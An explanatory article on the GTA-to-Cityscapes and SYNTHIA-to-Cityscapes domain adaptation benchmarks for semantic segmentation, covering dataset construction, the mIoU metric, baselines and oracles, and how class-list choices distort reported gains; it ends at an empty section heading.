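# Synthetic-to-real segmentation benchmarks: what GTA to Cityscapes and SYNTHIA to Cityscapes measure

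## What is a synthetic-to-real segmentation benchmark, and how is it run?

A synthetic-to-real segmentation benchmark measures how well a neural network labels real photographs after learning from computer-rendered pictures. The two standard ones use street scenes, seen roughly as a car's camera would record them. In GTA to Cityscapes, the labelled training pictures are frames from the video game Grand Theft Auto V. In SYNTHIA to Cityscapes, they come from a virtual city that researchers built for the purpose. Both test the network on Cityscapes, a collection of real photographs of streets in Germany and neighbouring countries. *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation for Semantic Image Segmentation* (Csurka, Volpi and Chidlovskii, 2021) describes these pairings as the classical set-up of its field, and researchers still report scores on them in 2026.

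### Why anyone would train on a video game

Semantic segmentation assigns every pixel of an image to a class such as road, car or person. It does not tell individual objects apart, so two pedestrians standing shoulder to shoulder become a single "person" region. Networks usually learn the task from examples, so someone has to supply images with every pixel already labeled with the correct class.

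Labelling photographs this way is slow because an annotator traces each object's outline by hand, and a street contains many objects. *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding* (Cordts, Enzweiler and colleagues, 2016) reports that annotation and quality control took more than an hour and a half per image. Cityscapes has 5,000 images labelled to that standard, so the work took more than 7,500 hours, or about four years of one person's full-time work. More detailed labels therefore usually mean a smaller dataset. Software has since sped up labelling for the common classes, though Csurka and colleagues note that a person still has to check the output.

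Rendered images avoid most of this because the software that draws a scene already records which surface ends up at each pixel, and the labels can come from that record. In *Playing for Data*, Richter, Vineet and colleagues (2016) labelled about 25,000 frames of Grand Theft Auto V in 49 hours. They estimated that tracing the labels by hand, as was done for Cityscapes, would have taken at least 12 person-years. The designers of a virtual city can also add snow, set the scene at dusk or change the pedestrians.

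A network trained only on rendered images tends to do badly on photographs, as Ros, Sellart and colleagues (2016) noted in *The SYNTHIA Dataset* when they released their virtual city. Both groups of dataset builders therefore promoted rendered images mainly as a supplement to labelled photographs. Ros and colleagues mixed six real images with four synthetic ones in each training batch. Richter and colleagues found that training on game frames plus a third of the training photographs in CamVid, an older street dataset, worked better than training on the full CamVid training set alone. The benchmarks are harder because they provide no labels for real photographs during training.

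### Domains, shifts and who may train on what

A domain is a population of images with its own look, content and labelling conventions. In practice, a dataset represents each domain, such as the GTA frames for one and the Cityscapes photographs for another. A domain shift is a difference between the domain a model is trained on and the domain it is tested on. Formally, the training images and their labels follow one probability distribution, P_S, and the test images follow a different one, P_T.

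S stands for source, the labelled domain that supplies the training data, and T for target, the domain where the model should perform well. Researchers distinguish several settings by which target data a model may use before the test.

GTA to Cityscapes and SYNTHIA to Cityscapes are benchmarks for unsupervised domain adaptation (UDA), in which a model is trained on labelled source images and unlabelled target images. UDA uses unlabelled target images because recording street scenes from a car costs much less than tracing the outlines of the objects in them.

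Domain generalisation trains a model on source data alone, with the aim that it works on domains it has never encountered. Schwonberg and Gottschalk (2025) argue in *Domain Generalization for Semantic Segmentation* that this is useful because unlabelled target images are not always available and the world has so many domains that it is hard to adapt to each.

Two further models serve as reference points. A source-only model trains on the source labels and is tested on the target without adaptation, which gives the baseline for measuring any gain. It is also the simplest attempt at domain generalisation, so the same score can appear in papers on both UDA and domain generalisation. An oracle trains with the target's own labels, which UDA is supposed to do without.

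### One run of GTA to Cityscapes

Hoffman, Wang and colleagues set up both tests in *FCNs in the Wild* (December 2016), which was, to their knowledge, the first paper on adapting segmentation networks. They trained on the labelled synthetic images, used the Cityscapes training photographs without labels, and scored the networks on the Cityscapes validation photographs. Cheon, Balasubramanian and Rameau still use essentially the same procedure in *Dual-Foundation Models for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026).

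1. **Agree on the classes.** The Cityscapes team annotated 30 classes and left the rare ones out of the scoring, which leaves 19. GTA has all 19. SYNTHIA, in the 9,400-image version now in use, has 16 of them, and current papers leave terrain, truck and train out of the average.
2. **Train the source-only model.** A network, usually one that has already learned general visual features from another image collection, trains on the 24,966 labelled GTA frames.
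3. **Train the adapted model.** The same kind of network trains on the GTA frames with their labels and on 2,975 Cityscapes training photographs without theirs. Most current methods generate pseudo-labels for the photographs, meaning that they treat some of a model's own predictions as if they were correct labels.
4. **Score both models.** Each one labels the 500 Cityscapes validation photographs, and a program compares the result with the human labels, pixel by pixel.
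5. **Add the oracle.** A network of the same design trains on the 2,975 Cityscapes photographs with their labels, and takes the same test.

The scarcity of labels in step 3 is artificial. All 2,975 photographs have public labels, but the benchmark's rules forbid using them in adaptation. Because these labels exist, researchers can train the oracle and measure how much the labels would have improved performance.

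The split between training and validation photographs matters too. Cordts and colleagues kept every city entirely within one part of the dataset, so no validation photograph comes from a city in the training photographs. The adapted model therefore faces streets that are new to it, and so does the oracle. But they are not very different streets. The same project recorded all of them, with the same camera system, in spring, summer and autumn, and it deliberately avoided heavy rain and snow. (Cityscapes also has 1,525 test photographs, whose labels the organisers withhold. The adaptation benchmarks do not use them.)

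In *What is the Added Value of UDA in the VFM Era?*, Englert, Kerssies and Dubbelman (2025) trained one network design in all three ways. The design builds on DINOv2, a vision foundation model, which is a general image encoder already trained on a very large image collection. The last column gives the mean intersection over union (mIoU), the benchmark's standard score out of 100.

| Model | GTA frames with labels | Cityscapes photographs | Cityscapes labels | mIoU |
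|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source-only | yes | no | no | 71.8 |
| Adapted | yes | yes | no | 79.8 |
| Oracle | no | yes | yes | 85.0 |

Adaptation added 8.0 points here and left the model 5.2 points short of the oracle. Neither figure can be worked out from the final score of 79.8 alone, since the network could have improved greatly through adaptation or scored nearly that high before it. Source-only scores were far lower in 2016, so the starting point can vary a lot.

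It is safer to treat the oracle as a reference point than as a limit. It shows what one network achieved with one set of labels, and a better network or more training data can beat it. In *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation through Self-Supervision*, Sun, Tzeng and colleagues (2019) describe the oracle as the best possible result. Englert and colleagues call it an upper bound, though they also list another fully supervised model at 86.0.

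### How the score works

The obvious way to grade a labelled image is pixel accuracy, the share of pixels with the right class. In street scenes this flatters a model, because road, buildings and sky fill most of the picture. The benchmarks use intersection over union (IoU) instead. For one class, it is

IoU = TP / (TP + FP + FN)

TP (true positives) counts the pixels of that class that the model labels correctly. FP (false positives) counts the pixels that it wrongly assigns to the class, and FN (false negatives) counts the pixels of the class that it assigns to something else. The mIoU is the plain average over the C classes in the test:

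mIoU = (IoU₁ + IoU₂ + … + IoU_C) / C

For example, an image might have 100 pixels, of which 90 are road and 10 are person. If a model labels all the road pixels correctly but labels 5 of the person pixels as road, its pixel accuracy is 95%. For road, TP is 90, FP is 5 and FN is 0, so the IoU is 90/95, or 94.7%. For person, TP is 5, FP is 0 and FN is 5, so the IoU is 5/10, or 50%. The mIoU is the average of the two, 72.4%. A model that labeled every pixel as road would still have a pixel accuracy of 90%, but its mIoU would be 45%, because its IoU for person would be 0.

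On the real benchmark, the program adds up the three counts over all 500 photographs before dividing, so it doesn't average scores from individual photographs. It skips pixels that the annotators marked as void.

Because every class has equal weight, a class that covers very few pixels counts for one nineteenth of the GTA to Cityscapes score, as much as road does. In the results that Cheon and colleagues collected, an adaptation method called ProDA scores 57.5 and a later one called DAFormer scores 68.3, a difference of 10.8 points. The IoU for the class "train" (the vehicle) rises from 1.0 to 65.1, which accounts for 3.4 of the 10.8 points.

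Within a class, however, large objects count for more than small ones. Suppose the 10 person pixels in the toy image were a nearby pedestrian of 9 pixels and a distant one of 1 pixel. A model that missed only the distant pedestrian would still have a person IoU of 90%. Cordts and colleagues proposed a second metric that corrects for the size of each object, but adaptation papers mostly report plain mIoU.

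A point here means one percentage point of mIoU. Papers often write points with a per cent sign, which regularly causes confusion because the sign can also mean a relative gain. Cheon and colleagues give their 1.3-point improvement over the best earlier method, from 76.1 to 77.4, as "+1.3%". Schlegel, Shubhangi and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language-Guided Pseudo-Labels...*, report a 5-point rise, from 20.0 to 25.0, as +25% because they measure it relative to the starting score.

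### Two meanings of "robust"

People often take a high score on these benchmarks as a sign of robustness to domain shift. Such robustness could mean two different things, which need different experiments to test.

To check whether a trained model works on other streets, researchers freeze it and test it on photographs from a dataset that played no part in its training. Englert and colleagues do this with WildDash2, a deliberately varied collection of driving scenes and conditions, and criticise UDA research for often skipping the check. The check is routine in domain generalisation. *Evaluation of Randomization through Style Transfer for Enhanced Domain Generalization* (2026) uses the common form, in which one network trains on GTA and its score is its average mIoU on Cityscapes and two other collections of real street photographs, BDD and Mapillary Vistas. The result would matter to a carmaker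 planning to use a single network in many countries.

Some papers also test whether a method works when it is retrained for another shift, reusing the training procedure but not the trained model. In 2016, Hoffman and colleagues retrained their method to adapt from synthetic to real images, between seasons in SYNTHIA, and between cities in Cityscapes, which they described as large, medium and small shifts respectively. Schlegel and colleagues apply one method to GTA to Cityscapes and then to waste sorting, where the source is laboratory pictures of rubbish and the target is a conveyor belt in a working recycling plant. An engineer choosing a method for a new factory would want to know the waste-sorting result, because they could reuse the method but not a network trained on German streets.

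A good answer to one of these questions does not guarantee a good answer to the other. For instance, the 2016 method of Hoffman and colleagues measures how much of the image each class usually fills in the source, and uses those figures to constrain its predictions on the target. This is sensible when both domains are views from a car, since road fills much of the picture in both GTA and Cityscapes. It might cause serious errors when the source shows waste items on a plain laboratory background and the target shows a crowded, dirty conveyor belt. Conversely, a recipe could succeed every time someone retrains it and still produce models that work only in the place they were adapted to.

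## How were the three datasets made, and what does the gap between them consist of?

Cityscapes photographs look different from GTA frames, and the camera may be in a different position. Some kinds of object are much rarer in Cityscapes, and the people who labelled the two datasets did not always mean the same thing by a word like "train". Most of these differences come from how each team built its dataset.

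### GTA: labelling a game without its source code

Grand Theft Auto V is a commercial product, so Richter and colleagues could not inspect its internals, but they could observe the traffic between the game and the graphics card. To draw a frame, a game sends the card meshes (the shapes of things), textures (the images that cover those shapes) and shaders (small programs that compute how a surface looks under the light), all through a standard software library. The researchers inserted a wrapper that recorded each call from the game before passing it to the library, and they saved every 40th frame of play.

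These recordings contain no labels. A mesh is a block of data in memory, and its location changes whenever the game restarts. The team therefore computed a fingerprint (a 128-bit hash) from the contents of each mesh, texture and shader, which stays the same across sessions. They also rendered every frame a second time with a special shader that recorded which mesh, texture and shader produced each pixel, instead of its colour.

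This second rendering divides a frame into patches, each with a single combination of mesh, texture and shader. A patch almost always lies within a single type of object, and its edges are exact, so nobody has to trace an outline. The annotator picks a class, such as sidewalk, and clicks on the patches that belong to it.

When the annotator clicks to label a patch, the software copies the label to every patch with the same combination in all the other frames. It also derived 2,295 looser rules from the labels as they accumulated. If a mesh had only appeared on cars, for instance, the software labeled any new patch with that mesh "car", whatever its texture. The first images took a while to label, but 98.7% of the frames already had labels on more than 90% of their area by the time the annotator reached them.

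The 49 hours of labelling covered 98.3% of the frames' pixel area, at an average of 7 seconds per image. Labels spread this easily even though the frames vary. More than a quarter of the combinations occur in only one frame, and half occur in four or fewer.

The saved frames lack the camera distortion that the game normally applies, because Richter and colleagues skipped that step to keep pixels and labels aligned. They also warn on the dataset's page that 60 of the label maps have a different resolution from their images. Because labels spread automatically, one wrong label for a car model can repeat wherever that model appears.

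### SYNTHIA: a city built for the purpose

Ros and colleagues could label SYNTHIA's images easily because they built its city themselves in the game engine Unity and knew what every object was. The city consists of blocks, such as streets, highways, parks and shops, which they can rearrange and recolour. It has four seasons, with snow in winter and flowers in spring, and its lighting covers sun, cloud and dusk.

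For the part of the dataset that they meant for training, they moved virtual cameras through the city at random, between 1.5 and 2 metres above the ground and with at least 10 metres between positions. At each position they took several frames, changing the cars and people, the light, and the textures of road and pavement. This gave 13,400 frames. (A further 200,000 frames come from a virtual car that drives through the city in each season.)

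The original SYNTHIA labels have 13 classes: sky, building, road, sidewalk, fence, vegetation, lane marking, pole, car, traffic sign, pedestrian, cyclist and miscellaneous. They match the scored Cityscapes classes poorly, because those also include wall, traffic light, bus and motorcycle, and separate the rider from the bicycle. The benchmark instead uses SYNTHIA-RAND-CITYSCAPES, a different set of 9,400 images from the same simulator, which has labels for all the scored Cityscapes classes except terrain, truck and train.

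The towns in SYNTHIA are European in style but less polished than those in GTA, according to the review *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation in Semantic Segmentation* (2020). They do not copy any of the real cities in Cityscapes (*A Curriculum Domain Adaptation Approach to the Semantic Segmentation of Urban Scenes*, 2018).

### Cityscapes: selected photographs, labelled by hand

Cordts and colleagues recorded Cityscapes in 50 cities, most of them German, with a camera behind the windscreen of a moving car. The 5,000 finely labelled images come from 27 cities, and 20,000 coarsely labelled ones come from the other 23. The team picked the 5,000 by hand for variety in objects, background and layout, so they are not a random sample of German driving. The team also chose not to record in heavy rain or snow. They divided the finely labelled images into training, validation and test sets with a similar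 mix of regions, city sizes and times of year.

The camera records a much wider range of brightness than an ordinary image file can hold, so the team compressed the range, using a separate setting for each photograph. They say this makes the pictures less realistic but easier to label. Some of the "real" look that researchers want their networks to handle therefore comes from image processing.

Annotators drew polygons from the back of the scene to the front, so they never had to trace the same boundary twice. To check the quality, two annotators labelled the same 30 images. They agreed on 96% of the pixels, and on 98% after the team left out pixels that either had marked as void, the label for unclear areas. Neither figure can be converted into an mIoU, because two people could disagree about every distant bicycle and still agree on 98% of the pixels.

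### The makers' own tests

The makers' experiments show why they promoted their images as a supplement to photographs. On CamVid, Richter and colleagues got an mIoU of 65.0 from the real training images and 43.6 from game frames alone. Adding the game frames to the real images raised the score by 3.9 points, to 68.9.

They also tested on KITTI, a street dataset from Karlsruhe, where they had just 100 real training images. Adding game frames to the training set raised the mean IoU over 11 classes from 59.0 to 61.6. Nearly all of this gain came from pedestrians, whose IoU rose from 1.0 to 29.7, which added 2.6 points to the mean. The other ten classes together hardly changed. Here the game frames mostly supplied examples of people, whom the network could barely recognise after training on the 100 photographs alone.

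Ros and colleagues compared the same three options on four real datasets. On CamVid, one of their networks scored 62.5% with SYNTHIA alone, 52.8% with 300 photographs, and 72.1% with both. On KITTI the figures were 47.1%, 51.5% and 59.4%.

These figures do not show that SYNTHIA is a better substitute for photographs than GTA. They are average per-class accuracies, where a class's accuracy is the share of its own pixels that the network labels correctly, so the pedestrian score does not fall when the network also labels a lamp post as a pedestrian. The team also shrank all images to 180 × 120 pixels, and the real training sets had only 200 or 300 images, against SYNTHIA's 13,400. The share of all pixels that this network labelled correctly fell on three of the four datasets when the team added SYNTHIA.

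### The score depends on which synthetic images

Since 2016, other teams have made synthetic street scenes that transfer to Cityscapes much better. For *Synscapes*, Wrenninge and Unger (2018) used path tracing, a slow technique from film effects that simulates how light travels through a scene. Game engines only approximate this. They also simulated the lens and the sensor, and generated a new scene for each of their 25,000 images. *All for One, and One for All* (Gómez, Silva and colleagues, 2023) introduced UrbanSyn, which has only 7,539 images. These are also path-traced, with street layouts from real maps, and 43% include atmospheric effects such as haze.

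The table shows the mIoU on Cityscapes for networks each trained on one dataset, without adaptation. Wrenninge and Unger trained the first two network designs, and Gómez and colleagues trained the more recent third design.

| Training images | FRRN | DeepLab v3+ | SegFormer |
|---|---|---|---|
| SYNTHIA | 21.8 | 32.7 | – |
| GTA | 20.9 | 32.2 | 47.8 |
| Synscapes | 45.2 | 50.4 | 54.3 |
| UrbanSyn | – | – | 63.3 |
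| Cityscapes, with labels | 68.3 | 76.6 | – |

Training SegFormer on UrbanSyn instead of GTA adds 15.5 points, with no Cityscapes photographs in training and less than a third as many images. The synthetic-to-real gap therefore depends on the pair of datasets and, to a large extent, on the network.

Neither of the two classic sources, GTA and SYNTHIA, consistently gives the higher score. SYNTHIA's scores in the table include zeros for the three classes it lacks, so this comparison uses only the 16 classes that both sources label. On those classes, DeepLab v3+ averages 38.9 with SYNTHIA and 35.0 with GTA. The older network in *Semantically Consistent Image-to-Image Translation for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Brehm, Scherer and Lienhart, 2021) averages 29.0 with SYNTHIA and 33.2 with GTA.

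Wrenninge and Unger take their results as strong evidence that realism matters. They also ran the test in reverse, and a DeepLab v3+ network trained on Cityscapes scored 63.6 on Synscapes, 45.8 on GTA and 23.9 on SYNTHIA. But they designed Synscapes to resemble Cityscapes in structure and content as well as in lighting and optics, so neither test separates the effect of realism from the effect of similar scenes.

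UrbanSyn beats Synscapes by 9.0 points. More than half of that gain comes from trucks, whose IoU rises from 25.1 to 69.1, and buses, which rise from 18.7 to 65.3. Cars rise only from 89.8 to 93.1. Both datasets use path tracing, and it is hard to see why better rendering would help buses so much more than cars. Differences in the vehicles themselves, or in how they appear in the scenes, seem a likelier explanation.

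### Appearance

The most direct way to isolate appearance is to repaint the synthetic images and change nothing else. Brehm and colleagues trained a network to make GTA frames look like Cityscapes photographs. The repainted frames had to fit their old labels, so the network could change colours, textures and light, but it could not move the camera or add a bicycle. A segmentation network trained on the original frames scored 30.5. When half of its training images were repainted, it scored 43.9. Their oracle scored 68.0, so repainting closed a little over a third of the gap.

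That third depends heavily on how good the repainting is. Weaker versions of the same system brought the score to between 38.1 and 42.9. The best version also learned from pseudo-labels for Cityscapes photographs, so its advantage might not come entirely from the repainting. I would not treat 13.4 points as the size of the appearance gap, but the result does show that appearance accounts for a good deal of the difference.

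*CARLA2Real* (2024) reports a similar result for CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. Making its images look more like photographs nearly doubled the IoU on Cityscapes, and this held for two virtual towns that look quite different. A network trained on the enhanced images also failed to generalise to the original renderings. The towns and their labels had not changed, so the change in appearance alone created a domain shift.

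GTA's scenery imitates Los Angeles, as *TACS* (2021) notes, so some of its visual difference from Cityscapes is due to climate. When Richter, Abu AlHaija and Koltun restyled GTA frames to look like Cityscapes in *Enhancing Photorealism Enhancement* (2021), their network added greenery to parched hills, smoothed the asphalt and made the cars glossier. *REGEN* (2025) aims to do similar restyling in real time, also with Cityscapes as the target, but its purpose is to make games look better, and it does not break the gap down into parts.

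The camera also contributes to the gap. *Camera simulation for robot simulation* (2022) adjusts GTA frames to match the white balance and exposure of Cityscapes, and finds very little sensor noise in either dataset, so noise probably contributes little. Synscapes allows a finer test because Wrenninge and Unger varied each property of its scenes independently. For a network trained on Cityscapes, motion blur and the height of the sun had the strongest effects on the score. Blur lowered the scores for poles, walls and fences the most.

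Lighting may affect scores even among photographs from the same camera. Cordts and colleagues found that a network scored 3.8 points higher on Cityscapes images from the end of the year than on the full test set, and 4.5 points higher on images from cold days. They suspect the cause is the softer light of cloudy autumn weather.

Texture seems to differ more than shape between synthetic and real images. In *Effective Use of Synthetic Data for Urban Scene Semantic Segmentation* (2018), Saleh, Aliakbarian and colleagues trained a classifier to tell whether an object came from Cityscapes or from VEIS, a simple virtual city they built. It was right 95.1% of the time when given the object's texture, but 70.0% of the time when given only the silhouette. The 70.0% partly reflects labelling, because the silhouettes of rendered objects are perfect and people drew the real ones by hand.

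Texture is still useful to a network, even though it transfers less well than shape. In a second experiment, the same team trained classifiers to name synthetic objects and tested them on real ones. With silhouettes alone, accuracy fell from 89.2% on synthetic objects to 81.0% on real ones. With texture, it fell slightly further, from 94.2% to 83.7%, but was still higher on the real objects than with silhouettes alone.

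Saleh and colleagues built a segmentation method on this idea. They used an ordinary segmentation network for road, sky and other background classes, because their textures look fairly natural in GTA, and an object detector for foreground classes such as cars and people, because they expected detectors to rely more on shape. This raised the mIoU from 32.8 to 38.0 with the same synthetic data. But the detector also raised the score from 56.2 to 60.0 when they trained both parts on labelled Cityscapes photographs, where there is no domain shift. Most of the gain might therefore just come from having a good detector.

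### Camera position and layout

Cityscapes shows the road from behind a windscreen. GTA mostly shows it from the position of a driver or a pedestrian, while the viewpoint in SYNTHIA varies a lot. Brehm and colleagues give these differences in viewpoint as the main reason SYNTHIA is further from Cityscapes than GTA. This is a reasonable guess, but they did not test it, and the DeepLab v3+ scores above do not fit it well.

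Layout differs even where the viewpoint is similar. In their 2021 work on restyling, Richter and colleagues found that GTA frames tend to have sky at the top, where Cityscapes photographs often have trees, and that the recording car's bonnet ornament appears at the bottom of the photographs. These differences cause trouble for methods that repaint images, which usually train against a second network, the discriminator, that tries to distinguish repainted images from real ones. If trees at the top of the picture mark an image as real, the easiest way to fool the discriminator is to paint trees into the sky. The label there is still "sky", so a segmentation network trained on the repainted image would learn to label trees as sky. To prevent this, the team trained the discriminator on small patches, sampled so that the real and synthetic ones had similar content.

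The effect of layout on the segmentation score is harder to judge. Cordts and colleagues predicted the most common label at each pixel position, without looking at the image, and got an mIoU of about 10. Position alone is therefore a weak guide, but layout could still have a larger effect on networks that combine position with what the image shows.

A cleaner experiment would render a street that someone has also photographed. Naver Labs Europe's *Virtual KITTI dataset* does this with scenes from KITTI to measure the gap between real and virtual images. Buildings and cars are in the same places and the field of view matches, so layout doesn't affect the comparison. Neither GTA nor SYNTHIA has matching scenes in Cityscapes.

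### Class frequencies

Synthetic datasets can contain unrealistic numbers of people and vehicles. *Just Drive* (2021) notes that some SYNTHIA images contain very high numbers of pedestrians. About 70% of Synscapes images contain a train, which Gómez and colleagues call unrealistic for a city. They found that each class takes up a broadly similar share of the pixels in GTA, Synscapes and UrbanSyn. The three datasets differ more in how many images contain each class, and GTA has fewer examples of buses and riders than the other two.

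Bicycles in GTA show that a network can fail to learn a class that is scarce in its training data. Wrenninge and Unger, Saleh and colleagues, and Brehm and colleagues all reported a bicycle IoU of 0.0 on Cityscapes for GTA-trained networks of 2018 to 2021. Wrenninge and Unger also tested a GTA-trained network on GTA itself, and the bicycle score was 0.00 there too, so the network had apparently never learned the class, rather than learning it and failing to transfer it to photographs. (Poles also scored zero in that test, although a GTA-trained network recognised them reasonably well in Cityscapes, so something may have been wrong with the GTA test labels.) SegFormer does better with the same frames, reaching 30.7 for bicycles.

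A class can also transfer poorly when the synthetic dataset has plenty of examples of it. A DeepLab v3+ network trained on Synscapes had an IoU of 89.9 for trains on other Synscapes images, but only 5.2 on Cityscapes. Scarcity cannot explain this drop, which is probably because the trains look different or because the label "train" covers different vehicles in the two datasets.

### Labelling conventions

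In Cityscapes, the class "train" includes trams. According to Brehm and colleagues, these look much like the buses in GTA, so a network that has learned GTA's classes perfectly will label a German tram as a bus and score lower in both classes. Even their adapted network scored 0.0 for trains. They also found a GTA car model that is consistently labelled "truck", the kind of error that automatic label spreading would multiply.

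VIPER provides a rough natural experiment because it comes from the same game as GTA but has different labels. It has no classes for riders or walls, and it doesn't count car windows as part of the car. Saleh and colleagues trained the same network on each dataset. The mean IoU was 23.9 with VIPER and 31.3 with GTA, although VIPER supplied more than seven times as many frames. The IoU for cars was 41.2 with VIPER and 77.8 with GTA. Together, cars and the two missing classes account for 3.4 of the 7.4 points. Labels cannot explain the whole gap, since the IoU for roads was also far lower with VIPER, at 36.9 against 80.5, and VIPER covers a wider range of weather.

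Brehm and colleagues tried to remove conventions from the comparison by retraining only the last layer of their GTA-trained network on Cityscapes labels. This layer uses the network's internal features to choose a class. Retraining it can move the boundary between "bus" and "train", but it cannot change which features the network extracts from the image. The score rose from 30.5 to 39.6, which closed about a quarter of the gap to the oracle's 68.0.

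Conventions may account for only part of those 9.1 points, because the new last layer also adjusts to the class frequencies of Cityscapes and to how the photographs look. For the same reason, we cannot add them to the 13.4 points from repainting and attribute the rest of the gap to layout.

The team then did the same to their fully adapted network, which had trained on repainted frames and unlabelled photographs. Its score rose 8.9 points, from 50.1 to 59.0. Adaptation had added almost 20 points, yet a few real labels still helped nearly as much as they had without it. This is roughly what one would expect if much of the benefit comes from learning labelling conventions, since a network can't learn from unlabelled photographs that Cityscapes counts a tram as a train.

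## How large is the gap, and what does a reported gain mean?

In the first published results on GTA to Cityscapes, from 2016, the source-only model scored 43 points below the oracle, compared with 13 points below in the 2025 results of Englert and colleagues. Adaptation added 6.0 points in 2016 and 8.0 in 2025. The newer result closed about 60% of the gap, compared with about 14% for the older one. However, the older result is a far larger percentage gain over the source-only score. These comparisons also depend on the baseline, the oracle and the list of classes.

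### The 2016 result, class by class

Hoffman and colleagues trained a network on GTA frames, and it scored 21.1 on Cityscapes. With their adaptation method it scored 27.1. For another experiment in the same paper, they trained the same network design on labelled Cityscapes photographs and got 64.0, which can serve as the oracle. The gain is then:

- 27.1 − 21.1 = 6.0 points
- 6.0 / 21.1 = 28% relative to the starting score
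- 6.0 / (64.0 − 21.1) = 14% of the gap

The paper reports "raw" and "relative" percentage gains, but not the share of the gap closed. The first of the method's two parts contributes 4.4% raw and about 20% relative, and the second contributes 1.6% raw and about 6% relative. The raw gains add up to the full 6.0 points. The relative gains don't add up to the overall 28%, partly because of rounding and partly because they compound, with the second measured from 25.5 instead of 21.1.

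Results also vary widely between classes, which the average doesn't show. The table covers nine of the 19 classes, and the last column is the change in each class divided by 19.

| Class | Source-only | Adapted | Trained on Cityscapes | Points added to the mIoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road | 31.9 | 70.4 | 96.2 | +2.0 |
| Building | 47.7 | 62.1 | 88.4 | +0.8 |
| Sidewalk | 18.9 | 32.4 | 76.0 | +0.7 |
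| Person | 36.0 | 44.1 | 74.8 | +0.4 |
| Rider | 1.0 | 4.2 | 46.0 | +0.2 |
| Traffic sign | 1.0 | 2.7 | 68.7 | +0.1 |
| Bicycle | 0.0 | 0.0 | 70.3 | 0.0 |
| Train | 0.0 | 0.0 | 44.7 | 0.0 |
| Pole | 16.0 | 10.9 | 53.5 | −0.3 |

Road alone accounts for a third of the 6.0-point gain, and road, building and sidewalk together account for 3.5 points of it. The median class gained 3.5 points. Scores for pole and truck fell, and traffic sign, rider, motorcycle, bicycle and train still scored below 5 after adaptation.

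### What a score of 21 is worth

Cordts and colleagues tested deliberately crude predictions that put an mIoU of 21 in context. Guessing from pixel position alone, as described earlier, scores about 10.

A second prediction copies the labels of a similar street. The team reduced the true labels of each test image to a grid of 16 by 8 cells, searched the training set for the annotation with the closest grid, and used that annotation at full resolution as the prediction. This scored 21.3, about the same as the GTA-trained network of 2016. Nobody could use this method in practice, because the search needs the test image's true labels. The comparison is rough, since the two teams may not have scored the same part of Cityscapes. Still, it shows how low the early baseline was, because a network trained on almost 25,000 labelled game frames did about as well as copying the labels of a different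 street that matched a very coarse version of the right answer.

The two predictions probably fail in different ways. The GTA-trained network gets over 60% of its total from the vegetation, car, sky and building classes. So it recognised much of what was in the photographs, but had very little success outside a few common classes.

When Cordts and colleagues reduced the true labels to a grid of 32 by 16 cells and enlarged them again, the result scored 63.8, close to the oracle's 64.0. The 2016 oracle was therefore about as accurate as a perfect labelling made of squares 64 pixels wide, which leaves plenty of room for improvement.

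### The same network can have very different baselines

A source-only score depends on more than the two datasets. In *Learning from Synthetic Data*, Sankaranarayanan, Balaji and colleagues (2017) trained an FCN-8s network on GTA and got 29.6 without adaptation. Earlier work on curriculum domain adaptation had reported 22.3 for the same network design and source dataset. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues attribute the difference to different experimental settings.

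Much of the difference comes from road, where the earlier team's IoU was 18.1 and the later team's was 73.5. Road alone accounts for 2.9 of the 7.3 points between the two baselines. The 73.5 is also higher than the 70.4 that Hoffman and colleagues reached on road after adaptation. They used a different network, so this doesn't prove that their gain on road was an artefact. But a change in the training set-up can produce a larger gain on road than theirs, so a gain of that size need not come from adaptation.

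The final scores are even harder to compare because the baselines differ. The curriculum method raised its baseline from 22.3 to 28.9, and Hoffman and colleagues reached 27.1. Both adapted models scored below the 29.6 that Sankaranarayanan and colleagues got with no adaptation. Their method, the newest of the three, then raised that score to 37.1. Its final score was 8.2 points higher than the curriculum method's, but its gain over its own baseline was only 0.9 points larger.

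Image size is one of the settings that matter. On SYNTHIA to Cityscapes, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues repeated their experiment at three sizes:

| Image size | Source-only | Adapted | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 × 256 | 21.5 | 31.3 | 9.8 |
| 640 × 320 | 23.2 | 34.5 | 11.3 |
| 1024 × 512 | 26.8 | 36.1 | 9.3 |

The largest images give the highest final score but the smallest gain, so a paper could report a larger gain by using the middle size.

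### SYNTHIA: 19, 16 or 13 classes

A further complication with SYNTHIA to Cityscapes is that papers average over different numbers of classes. Hoffman and colleagues averaged over all 19 Cityscapes classes, including three that SYNTHIA lacks and that were certain to score zero, and reported a rise from 14.7 to 17.0. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues left out those three classes when they listed the same result, and reported a rise from 17.4 to 20.2. Their figures are higher only because the same sum is divided by 16 instead of 19.

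Many papers use a third version with 13 classes, which by convention also leaves out wall, fence and pole. *Semi-supervised Domain Adaptation based on Dual-level Domain Mixing for Semantic Segmentation* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2021) and *IIDM* (2023) both train on 16 classes and report 13, so their 13-class results exclude three classes the networks were trained on.

The per-class scores from 2016 are enough to work out all three versions, including the matching oracle:

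| Classes in the average | Source-only | Adapted | Oracle | Gain in points | Relative gain | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 14.7 | 17.0 | 64.0 | 2.3 | 16% | 4.7% |
| 16 | 17.4 | 20.2 | 67.4 | 2.8 | 16% | 5.5% |
| 13 | 20.2 | 22.9 | 72.7 | 2.7 | 14% | 5.2% |

The adapted score over 16 classes and the source-only score over 13 are both 20.2, so switching to the shorter list raises the source-only score as much as adaptation does. The share of the gap that adaptation closes stays near 5% on both lists because the oracle's score also rises.

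The effect is just as large for later, better models. *DAFormer* (Hoyer, Dai and Van Gool, 2021) reports a mean IoU of 60.9 on SYNTHIA to Cityscapes over 16 classes, 5.4 points above the best earlier method. Its per-class scores average 67.4 over the usual 13 classes, so the choice of classes changes the score by 6.5 points, more than the gain over the earlier method. Much of this difference comes from the fence class, which is left out of the 13-class list and has an IoU of only 6.5.

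Comparing the two benchmarks is risky for the same reason. *Alleviating Semantic-level Shift* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2020) lists an adaptation method that scores 42.4 from GTA and 46.7 from SYNTHIA. The higher score doesn't show that SYNTHIA is the better source, because the GTA score covers 19 classes and the SYNTHIA score covers only 13. The paper's oracle score also rises, from 65.9 on the 19 classes to 73.8 on the 13.

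(The usual 13 are not the 13 classes of the original SYNTHIA labels. Hoffman and colleagues used a list closer to the original for their tests between seasons.)

### What the oracle depends on

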